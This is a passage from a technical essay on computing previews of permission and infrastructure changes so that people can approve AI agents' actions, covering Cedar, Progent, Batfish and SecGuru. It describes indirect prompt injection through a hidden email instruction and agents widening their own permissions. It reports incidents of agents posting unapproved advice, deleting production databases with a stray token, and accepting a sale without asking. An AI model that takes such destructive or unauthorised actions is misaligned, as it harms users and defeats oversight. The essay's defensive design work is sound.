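If `gained` has no solution, the program can usually let the change through without asking for approval. This keeps prompts rare, because people who see too many stop reading them carefully. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives approval fatigue as a reason not to rely on human approval as the main control over agents.

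The rule misses harmful losses of access and the removal of a deny that would have limited a later change. It also misses access that has built up gradually, so the comparison against the fixed reference still has to run.

The rule also will not prevent many prompts when the user requests access, because every such change grants something. In those cases, the only way to save the user time is to keep the message short.

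### When the agent's own permissions grow

An agent that can widen its own permissions can escape the limits the company set, so a person should review every such change, even one that matches the request. The roles the agent can take on and the right to edit policies count as its own permissions, because they lead to further access that a direct comparison does not show. The agent must also have no permission to change the preview program or its approval records.

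Agents often take more privilege than they need. In 544 test scenarios, six of eleven agents chose a tool with excessive privileges more than 30% of the time, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). The paper proposes giving agents information about privileges while they plan, since most existing controls act only when a call arrives. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries instructing agents to prefer tools with minimal privileges and to retry at the same level before escalating. It also tries further training that teaches a model to treat escalation as a last resort. Either remedy might reduce excessive proposals, but a reviewer would still have to catch the rest.

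Agents can also have permissions that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as when one reads customer records and another posts to a public site. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing such combinations when a company designs its systems, partly to decide where to require approval. The preview program could use the same analysis to decide which agents to treat as one when it applies this rule.

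### Showing "unknown" as unknown

If the solver times out or the program cannot read a relevant policy, the message should state what is missing, for example "Could not determine whether employees gain access to payroll/*: 9 identity policies were unreadable." Approvers could mistake a blank space for a clean result, and an unqualified FAIL like the one CheckNoNewAccess returns could lead them to dismiss true warnings.

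### Checks in deployment pipelines

Many teams describe their cloud resources in template files, and an automated pipeline applies each new version. AWS offers a program designed to run in such pipelines for CloudFormation, its own template format. The program extracts the access policies from a template, runs Access Analyzer's checks on them and stops the deployment if there is a finding. It covers all identity policies but only some kinds of resource policy. A similar tool handles templates for Terraform, a widely used alternative to CloudFormation, and can run the checks for new, named and public access as well as basic validation. AWS's instructions show how to run this tool automatically on GitHub.

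These pipelines check an agent's template the same way they check a person's. If the company compares each policy with the payroll reference, the pipeline would stop the "reports" edit whoever wrote it. But the pipeline checks only changes submitted as templates, so an agent with direct access to the storage service could bypass it.

### AgentCore Policy

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its Policy feature, which AWS first offered as a preview in 2025, restricts which tools an agent can use. The agent's calls go through a gateway that refuses each call unless a rule written in Cedar permits it under the current conditions. For example, a rule might allow a customer-service agent to give refunds of less than $500.

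The gateway evaluates the rules outside the model, so an agent cannot bypass them through persuasion. Some conditions depend on facts the model cannot alter, such as a customer tier from a signed login token. Others check values the model chose, such as the size of the refund. When the gateway sends the agent its list of tools, it leaves out any tool the rules would always refuse.

An administrator can describe a rule in plain English. A language model translates it into Cedar, and Cedar's analysis tools then look for signs of a mistake. AWS gives examples of what they find:

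- A discount rule permits orders of at least 100 units or of fewer than 100, which allows every order.
- A refund rule requires the customer to be both Gold and Platinum, which no customer can be, so it allows nothing.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, but another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers, so the first has no effect.

The first is what AWS means by an overly permissive rule. The check is useful but narrow, because it flags only rules that allow every request of some kind. If somebody typed a refund limit of $50,000 instead of $500, the rule would presumably pass because it would still refuse some refunds.

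AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that a new rule can go through these checks together with all the rules already in force. With `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, the service rejects the rule if there are any findings. With `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, it only checks that the rule fits the tools' definitions, for example that every tool the rule mentions exists. According to AWS, an administrator can also have the service log its decisions without enforcing them, much like Microsoft's report-only mode.

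Cedar's comparison tool can describe a change to the rules. In AWS's example, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An edit narrows the exception to orders that include such a product *and* exceed 200 units. The extra condition looks like a restriction, but it makes the exception smaller and the permission larger. Let *q* be the number of units and `limited` mean that the order includes a limited-edition product:

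```
old    = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬limited
new    = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(limited ∧ q > 200)
gained = limited ∧ 50 ≤ q ≤ 200
```

The tool labels discounts "More permissive" and refunds, which the edit did not change, "Equivalent". An approver would learn more from the last line of the formula, which means that orders of 50 to 200 units that include a limited-edition product now qualify.

AgentCore Policy limits what an agent can do, but it would not preview the effect of the "reports" edit. If the agent has a tool for changing bucket policies, a Cedar rule can restrict that tool to certain buckets or users. The rule receives the new bucket policy only as text in the tool call, so it could allow or deny the call but could not detect that a capital letter gives access to the payroll files.

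### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is the closest research system to the approval step. It is designed to protect agents from indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Progent keeps a policy listing the tool calls the agent may make for its current task. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

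An SMT solver classifies each update. If the new policy allows any tool call that the old one did not, so that `gained` has a solution, Progent treats the update as an expansion and requires approval. Otherwise the update is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

| What the agent reads | Proposed update | Result |
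|---|---|---|
| Alice's list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat program | allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name, "alice" | allow Slack messages only to "alice" | narrowing, automatic |
| Recent emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | if the model falls for it, allow sending email | expansion, needs approval |

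The solver cannot distinguish the first expansion, which is legitimate, from the last, which is an attack, because both follow from text in an email. Only the approver can do that. A good message would therefore include where the request came from, in this case either an email the user had asked the agent to follow or one the agent happened to read.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. The initial policy alone reduced this to 2.5%, and with policy updates and automatic approval of every expansion, the rate was 1.0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so they conclude that human approval would add little work. That seems reasonable for an agent doing office tasks, but the share of expansions would be much higher for an agent whose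 job is granting access.

They also report that attacks never succeeded when a person reviewed the policies. This result assumes that the person has strong security awareness and rejects, for example, any update that adds an attacker's address, so it does not show how often real approvers would notice such an update. On a second benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded with expansions approved automatically. Most of these used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones, and Shi and colleagues believe people would struggle to spot them too.

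*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct policies and because malicious text in a tool's result could lead an update to loosen those policies. The solver check in the current version largely addresses the second problem, since such an update now needs approval. The first problem remains because, if the initial policy is too broad, the agent can misuse the extra permissions without expanding the policy.

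Progent has the same limit as AgentCore Policy when a tool call changes a policy. It compares sets of allowed tool calls, not the access that results from a call. Once somebody approves a rule that lets the agent replace the "reports" policy with any text, the agent is allowed to make the change that leaks the payroll data.

Other systems narrow an agent's permissions differently. AgenTRIM, for instance, checks tool definitions in advance and then filters the available tools at each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for comparing such systems, and argues that tests should measure blocked attacks, wrongly refused calls, and the burden on users.

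The tools that limit an agent and the ones that describe a change do different jobs, and an approver needs both:

| Tool | What it can stop | What it tells a person about a change |
|---|---|---|
| Template checks in a pipeline | a deployment | PASS or FAIL, sometimes with a statement number |
| AgentCore Policy | an agent's tool call | faults in the rules for the agent |
| Progent | an agent's tool call, or an expansion of its policy | that the agent's policy would expand |
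| Cedar's comparison tool | nothing by itself | a verdict for each kind of action |
| Access previews | nothing by themselves | findings about outside access |

None of them produces the second message in the "reports" example. A company could probably build a version of it from existing parts. The least certain of those parts is the translation of the user's request.

### Meta's forum advice, March 2026

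A software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval, and the answer was partly wrong. Another employee followed it, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data.

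A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident with "other checks". A preview would be such a check. The reports do not identify the employee's action, but if it changed a policy that the preview tool could analyse, a line like "these engineers gain access to user data" would have appeared before the change took effect.

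The agent in this incident changed nothing itself, so a program that inspected only agents' tool calls would have missed the policy change. The preview therefore has to cover every policy change, including those that people make on an agent's advice.

### An outage at AWS and a keyboard sale

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, AWS's coding agent, had caused an outage the previous December. According to TechTarget, the newspaper's anonymous source said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputed this and attributed the outage, which affected a tool for tracking cloud costs in one region, to user error and "a misconfigured role". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon has since required peer review for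 access to production systems.

Both accounts can be true, since a broad role would have let the agent delete whatever it decided to delete. A preview listing "can delete the production environment" could have helped when somebody gave the role its permissions, or when the engineer started the agent with that role. Peer reviewers would need that kind of information too, because a role's name does not show what it allows.

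In a smaller case in September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. The reviewer had expected Muse to ask before accepting offers, but later realised he had set a permission to "Always" allow. Meta said it would make the prompt clearer. Choosing "Always" gives the agent a standing approval, which widens its own permissions. A computed description of that change could have read, "Muse can accept offers and share your address without asking you."

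A permission preview would have shown nothing when Kiro deleted the environment or Muse accepted the offer, because neither action changed who had access to what.

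## Which other agent actions can be described this way

Agents also run commands, install software, share documents and change firewalls. A program could compute the effect of the "reports" edit because four things were true:

- The edit had an exact meaning, since every statement in a policy matches a definite set of requests.
- One known procedure, the rules for combining statements and policies, decides every request.
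- The program could read nearly everything the outcome depended on. It could not read the contractor's account, so it listed that part as unknown.
- The program could work out the answer without making the change.

Access policies meet these conditions partly because their designers kept them separate from ordinary programs. Fisler and colleagues warn against writing access rules into a program's own code. Checking the rules then requires analysing a general-purpose program full of unrelated operations.

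The complete change must also exist before it takes effect. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes organisations where the exact change to a router may not exist until an engineer logs in and types it. An agent that types commands into a live session creates the same problem.

### How common agent actions compare

| Action | Fit | Reason |
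|---|---|---|
| Granting access to a database table | good | The database applies documented rules and lists its own roles and grants. Stored functions that run with their owner's rights can open further data. |
| Adding a Kubernetes role | good | Roles only add permissions, so a program can list what each user gains. |
| Changing a file's mode | good | A few settings on the file and the folders above it decide who can open it. |
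| Editing a firewall rule | good | Packets have fixed fields and filters have exact rules, but other devices also affect whether traffic arrives. |
| Sharing a document | partial | A program can list the people named, but not everyone who might receive a link or a copy. |
| Connecting an app to an account (OAuth) | partial | The list of permissions is exact, but nobody can compute what the app will do with them. |
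| Applying an infrastructure plan | partial | A program can list what would be created, changed or destroyed, but some values exist only afterwards. |
| Deleting a database | partial | Nobody's permissions change. A program can list the data that would disappear, but not everything that relies on it. |
| Running a shell command | poor | The command can start any program. |
| Deploying code | poor | The effect depends on the code and on what users later send it. |
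| Installing a package | poor | Installation may run scripts by the package's author, and other programs will run its code later. |

The simplest of these actions can be previewed without a solver. On Unix-like systems, a file's mode holds separate settings for its owner, its group and everyone else, and the system applies only the first of these that fits the user. If a file's group may not read it but everyone else may, adding an employee to that group stops them from reading it, although the command appears to give them access. A program can find this by checking every existing user against the file before and after the change.

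In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, someone who can start new workloads can usually also use the passwords stored in the same part of the system. A preview should warn about this password access on its own line.

### Comparing two versions of a firewall

A firewall rule matches packets by source and destination address, protocol, and port, a number that identifies the service. Batfish's *Safely refactoring ACLs and firewall rules* calls rule changes among the riskiest updates to a network, because a small error can block critical services or expose sensitive ones. Many routers apply the first rule that matches a packet. In this invented list, port 445 carries Windows file sharing:

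```
R1  deny    anyone → 10.0.0.0/8   port 445
R2  permit  anyone → 10.0.0.0/8   any port
```

Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, translate such a list from the top down. A permit rule becomes "this rule or the rest of the list", a deny rule becomes "not this rule, and the rest of the list", and the end of the list is false. If somebody swaps the two lines, the formulas are:

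```
old    = ¬R1 ∧ (R2 ∨ false)  =  R2 ∧ ¬R1
new    = R2 ∨ (¬R1 ∧ false)  =  R2
gained = new ∧ ¬old          =  R1 ∧ R2
```

The swap opens file sharing to everyone, although the text of both rules stays the same.

SecGuru also describes the difference between the two versions. It finds one packet that only one version allows, then widens each field in turn for as long as every packet in the range is still part of the difference. For the swapped rules, this gives a box containing every source address, every destination in 10.0.0.0/8 and port 445. SecGuru then excludes that box and looks for another packet, until none remain. Access Analyzer's findings can overstate the difference, but SecGuru's boxes cover it exactly, so an approver can rely on them for losses as well as gains.

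Microsoft has used SecGuru in Azure since 2013, including to check changes before engineers make them, according to *Validating datacenters at scale*. Microsoft writes that SecGuru replaced manual "what-if" reviews of firewall updates. In one case, updates to a list of more than 3,000 rules often caused outages. Engineers wrote down which traffic had to keep flowing or stay blocked, tested each edit against this record, and cut the list to fewer than 1,000 lines without a major outage. Jayaraman and colleagues report that SecGuru stopped several incorrect changes but do not give a count.

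### Whether traffic arrives

A packet usually crosses several devices, each with its own routes and filters. Batfish reads every device's configuration, simulates the routes the devices would choose, and searches for traffic that arrives under one version of the network but not the other. Batfish's *Differential Questions* calls this comparison differential reachability.

Batfish's *Introduction to Forwarding Change Validation* describes an engineer who wants outside web traffic to reach a server called host-www. Routers at the network's border block this traffic, and a router closer to the servers has a second filter that should admit web traffic only to host-www. The engineer therefore opens the border to web traffic for the whole group of servers. A test confirms that outsiders can reach host-www.

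Batfish then searches for any change other than outside web traffic to host-www. It finds that a packet the border used to drop now reaches host-db, the database server. The inner filter covered 2.128.0.0/16 when it should have covered 2.128.1.0/24. This error did no harm while the border blocked the traffic, and comparing only the edited border filters would not have revealed it.

The same page has an example of lost access. An engineer moves traffic from one central router to another to allow maintenance on the first. The second router still has an old route that discards traffic for host-www, and the comparison reveals this before the change goes live. It shows the packet's path under both versions, including the route or filter that determined each step, so the engineer can see why host-www would lose access.

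The search is fast enough for routine use. On a network of 2,735 devices, Brown and colleagues needed about five minutes on a laptop to load the configurations, compute the routes and answer 100 questions about which traffic reaches a destination.

### When the list of differences is too long

*Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes engineers at a large cloud provider who already had a computed comparison. They wanted to move one stream of traffic away from a region, and needed four attempts over three weeks. The first attempt changed nothing, because routers in another region had a setting that took priority. The second moved the stream, but a typo also moved traffic that should have stayed. The third corrected the typo, and the engineers then noticed that the original stream still passed through part of the region. The second comparison had also shown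 this fault, but they had missed it among the many differences the typo caused.

This is only one case, but in it professionals overlooked a fault that was on their list. Their comparisons contain anywhere from tens of differences to more than 10,000, and an experienced engineer can check only tens a day. At 50 a day, 10,000 would take 200 working days, so engineers sometimes check a sample. Xu and colleagues add that a change missing from the list is harder to notice than a bad change on it.

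The tool Rela lets engineers specify the intended change and require everything else to stay the same. It shows only the traffic that violates this specification, much as `unexpected` does for the "reports" bucket. The three-week change moved more than 100,000 traffic flows, but its specification takes about ten lines. Of the complex, high-risk changes to that network over seven months, 93% had specifications with fewer than ten terms, and Rela checked 80% of all these changes within 20 minutes.

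Engineers still have to decide exactly what they want. "Move the traffic to the new path" could mean using every available route along that path or any one of them. *Differential Network Analysis* (2022), a slide presentation, makes the related point that it is hard to choose which properties to recheck after a change, because the change can break seemingly unrelated ones. A rule that nothing else may change avoids that choice.

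### Document sharing, app consent and infrastructure plans

When an agent shares a document with named people, the sharing service can list who gains access. If it shares with a group, people who join the group later can gain access without another approval. If it creates a link that works for anyone, the company knows which document is exposed but not who will read it. Removing the link later does not retrieve copies people have already made.

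The OAuth standard lets a user give one application limited access to their account in another. A consent screen might list "read and change all your calendars". A program can compute `gained` exactly by comparing that list with the permissions the application already has. The approver learns only the limits of what the application may do. Providers often offer broad permissions, so an application that needs one calendar may have to ask for access to every calendar.

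Infrastructure plans come closest to a full preview of consequences. Terraform can compare a template with the existing resources and list what it would create, change or destroy. Some settings cannot change on an existing database, so editing one line can make Terraform destroy the database and build an empty replacement. The plan shows this deletion, while a text comparison shows only the edited word. The plan is incomplete when a value, such as a new server's address, does not exist until Terraform applies the plan. If a policy in the same template depends on that value, an access preview has to treat part of the result as unknown.

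### Why no tool can predict every program

A shell command can start any program, so a tool that previewed every command correctly would have to predict what any program does. This is impossible. Suppose somebody claims that their program, `preview`, can tell whether running any given script would delete the payroll folder. Anyone could then write this script:

```
if preview(this script) = "deletes payroll":
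    stop
else:
    delete payroll/
```

If `preview` reports that the script deletes the folder, the script stops without deleting anything, and if it reports the opposite, the script deletes the folder. Either answer is wrong, and a tool that never answers also fails. A script could be written the same way for opening a port or sending a password. More generally, Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no method can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property.

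The argument does not rule out a tool that sometimes returns "unknown", and many commands are easy to preview. `rm -r payroll/` deletes one folder, and a program can list the files in it. The more common obstacle is that a command's text often does not contain the code that will run. One popular way to install software is to download a script and run it immediately, so the effect depends on what a remote server sends at that moment. The server could send a harmless script to the checker and a different one to the agent.

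Running the program in an isolated copy of the system shows only what it does in that run. The program could behave differently next week or when it detects a test environment.

An approver can more reliably review the limits on the program. An operating system can restrict a script to certain folders and network addresses, and those restrictions meet the four conditions. A message such as "This script can change files in project/ and cannot reach the network" is true whatever the script contains, as long as the restrictions have no flaws. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that a coding agent destroyed a developer's files at that speed. A person could not have reviewed those deletions one at a time but could have decided beforehand which folders the agent could change.

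### Damage without a permission change

The strongest objection to permission previews is that an agent with broad rights never needs to ask for more. PocketOS, a car rental software company, lost its database this way. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent found a token (a stored credential) in a file unrelated to its task. Jer Crane, the founder, had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but it also worked for everything else in Railway's API, including deleting storage. No policy changed when the agent used the token, so `gained` and `lost` were both empty.

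A preview could have helped earlier, when Crane created the token. He said that Railway gave no warning of the token's full authority and that he would never have stored it had he known. He said this in hindsight, but a line such as "This token can delete every storage volume" is short and hard to misread. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* also describes a token meant for a limited function that carried broad permissions. Financial Express reports that the founder later confirmed the data's recovery, but Techzine reports that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered.

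Previewing a grant helps less when the agent needs broad access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. If the agent's job was to manage files there, someone might well have approved the line "can delete files on the production server" in the preview.

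Someone approving a deletion needs a list of the data it would remove. For PocketOS, the important facts were that the volume held live data and that deleting it would also delete the backups. Railway had documented the second fact, so a program could have included it in a warning. The deletion would also have had to wait for an answer, and neither account describes a confirmation step.

### Large gains, small gains and purpose

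A count of real people and files, like a count of possible requests, is a poor guide to how serious a change is. Letting 5,000 employees read the canteen menu adds 5,000 pairs of person and file, while letting one program edit the "reports" policy adds only one, though it may be the more serious change. Companies can partly solve this by marking sensitive data and powerful permissions in advance and listing them first, but an unmarked file of salaries would still appear near the bottom.

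A preview also cannot show whether a grant serves a legitimate purpose. Suppose an attacker takes over an employee's account and tells the agent, "Give our new auditor, account 333, access to the third-quarter reports." The agent drafts an edit that does exactly this, and the program correctly places the gain under "part of the request". As with the findings of Backes and colleagues, somebody still has to judge whether the access is appropriate. For access by outsiders, the approver therefore needs a way to confirm the request without relying on the agent or the requester, such as a supplier list with account numbers.

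This limit is serious, but it also applies to reviewing the policy text. With a preview, the approver at least doesn't have to work out the access before judging its purpose.

### Trust in a precise-looking report

A message stating that "212 employees gain" access looks authoritative, even if the program misinterpreted one of the policies. For example, the Batfish tutorial tells engineers that they can deploy a change "with complete confidence" after the checks, but Brown and colleagues, who built Batfish, write that their testing does not guarantee that its models match reality. They traced most errors to undocumented behaviour, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to an undefined rule.

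Batfish's developers built small networks with real device software, including deliberately unusual configurations, and compared the results with Batfish's every day. They also found that an imperfect model can still expose serious mistakes. That is a good reason to use a preview to find problems, but a weaker reason to approve a change automatically when the preview finds none.

Approvers would probably not read a long list of assumptions at the bottom of each message, so the message should show only the gaps that could change their decision. The program's owners should test the general assumptions separately by trying a sample of the predicted requests against the live system.

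### What carries over without a solver

Many of the habits behind a good permission preview need no formal analysis. A program could produce this invented message by querying a storage service before an agent deletes a volume:

```
DELETE storage volume "data-7"

LOST         the live "bookings" database, last used 2 minutes ago
             all 90 backups, which are on the same volume
GAINED       nothing
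EXAMPLE      booking 48213, made today at 09:14, would disappear
NOT CHECKED  whether copies exist outside this hosting provider

Command: volume delete data-7
```

The result comes before the command because the approver needs to decide about the bookings, which the command's name does not mention. Listing losses and gains separately also helps with less dramatic changes. For example, a deployment might add a payment method and remove one that some customers still use, and an agent's summary could easily mention only the addition.

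The example booking is a witness. Brown and colleagues found that the choice of witness matters, because a solver might pick the address 1.1.1.1 for a packet and confuse engineers whose networks could never contain it. Batfish now prefers likely addresses and common kinds of traffic. It also shows a packet that gets through beside one that does not. If the two differ only in their source port, the engineer knows to check how the network handles source ports. A preview of a document share could similarly name one person who would gain access and one similar person who would not.

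The line about what the program did not check matters most for shell commands and packages, where it may be the longest part of the message. For example, "This package runs an installation script that nobody has reviewed" is accurate, though less satisfying than a list of effects.

A separate checker should write all of this from the service's own records. A second language model that reads and describes the agent's script is a weaker safeguard, because text hidden in the script could mislead both models. For the deletion above, the checker does not need a model because it only has to look up what is on the volume.
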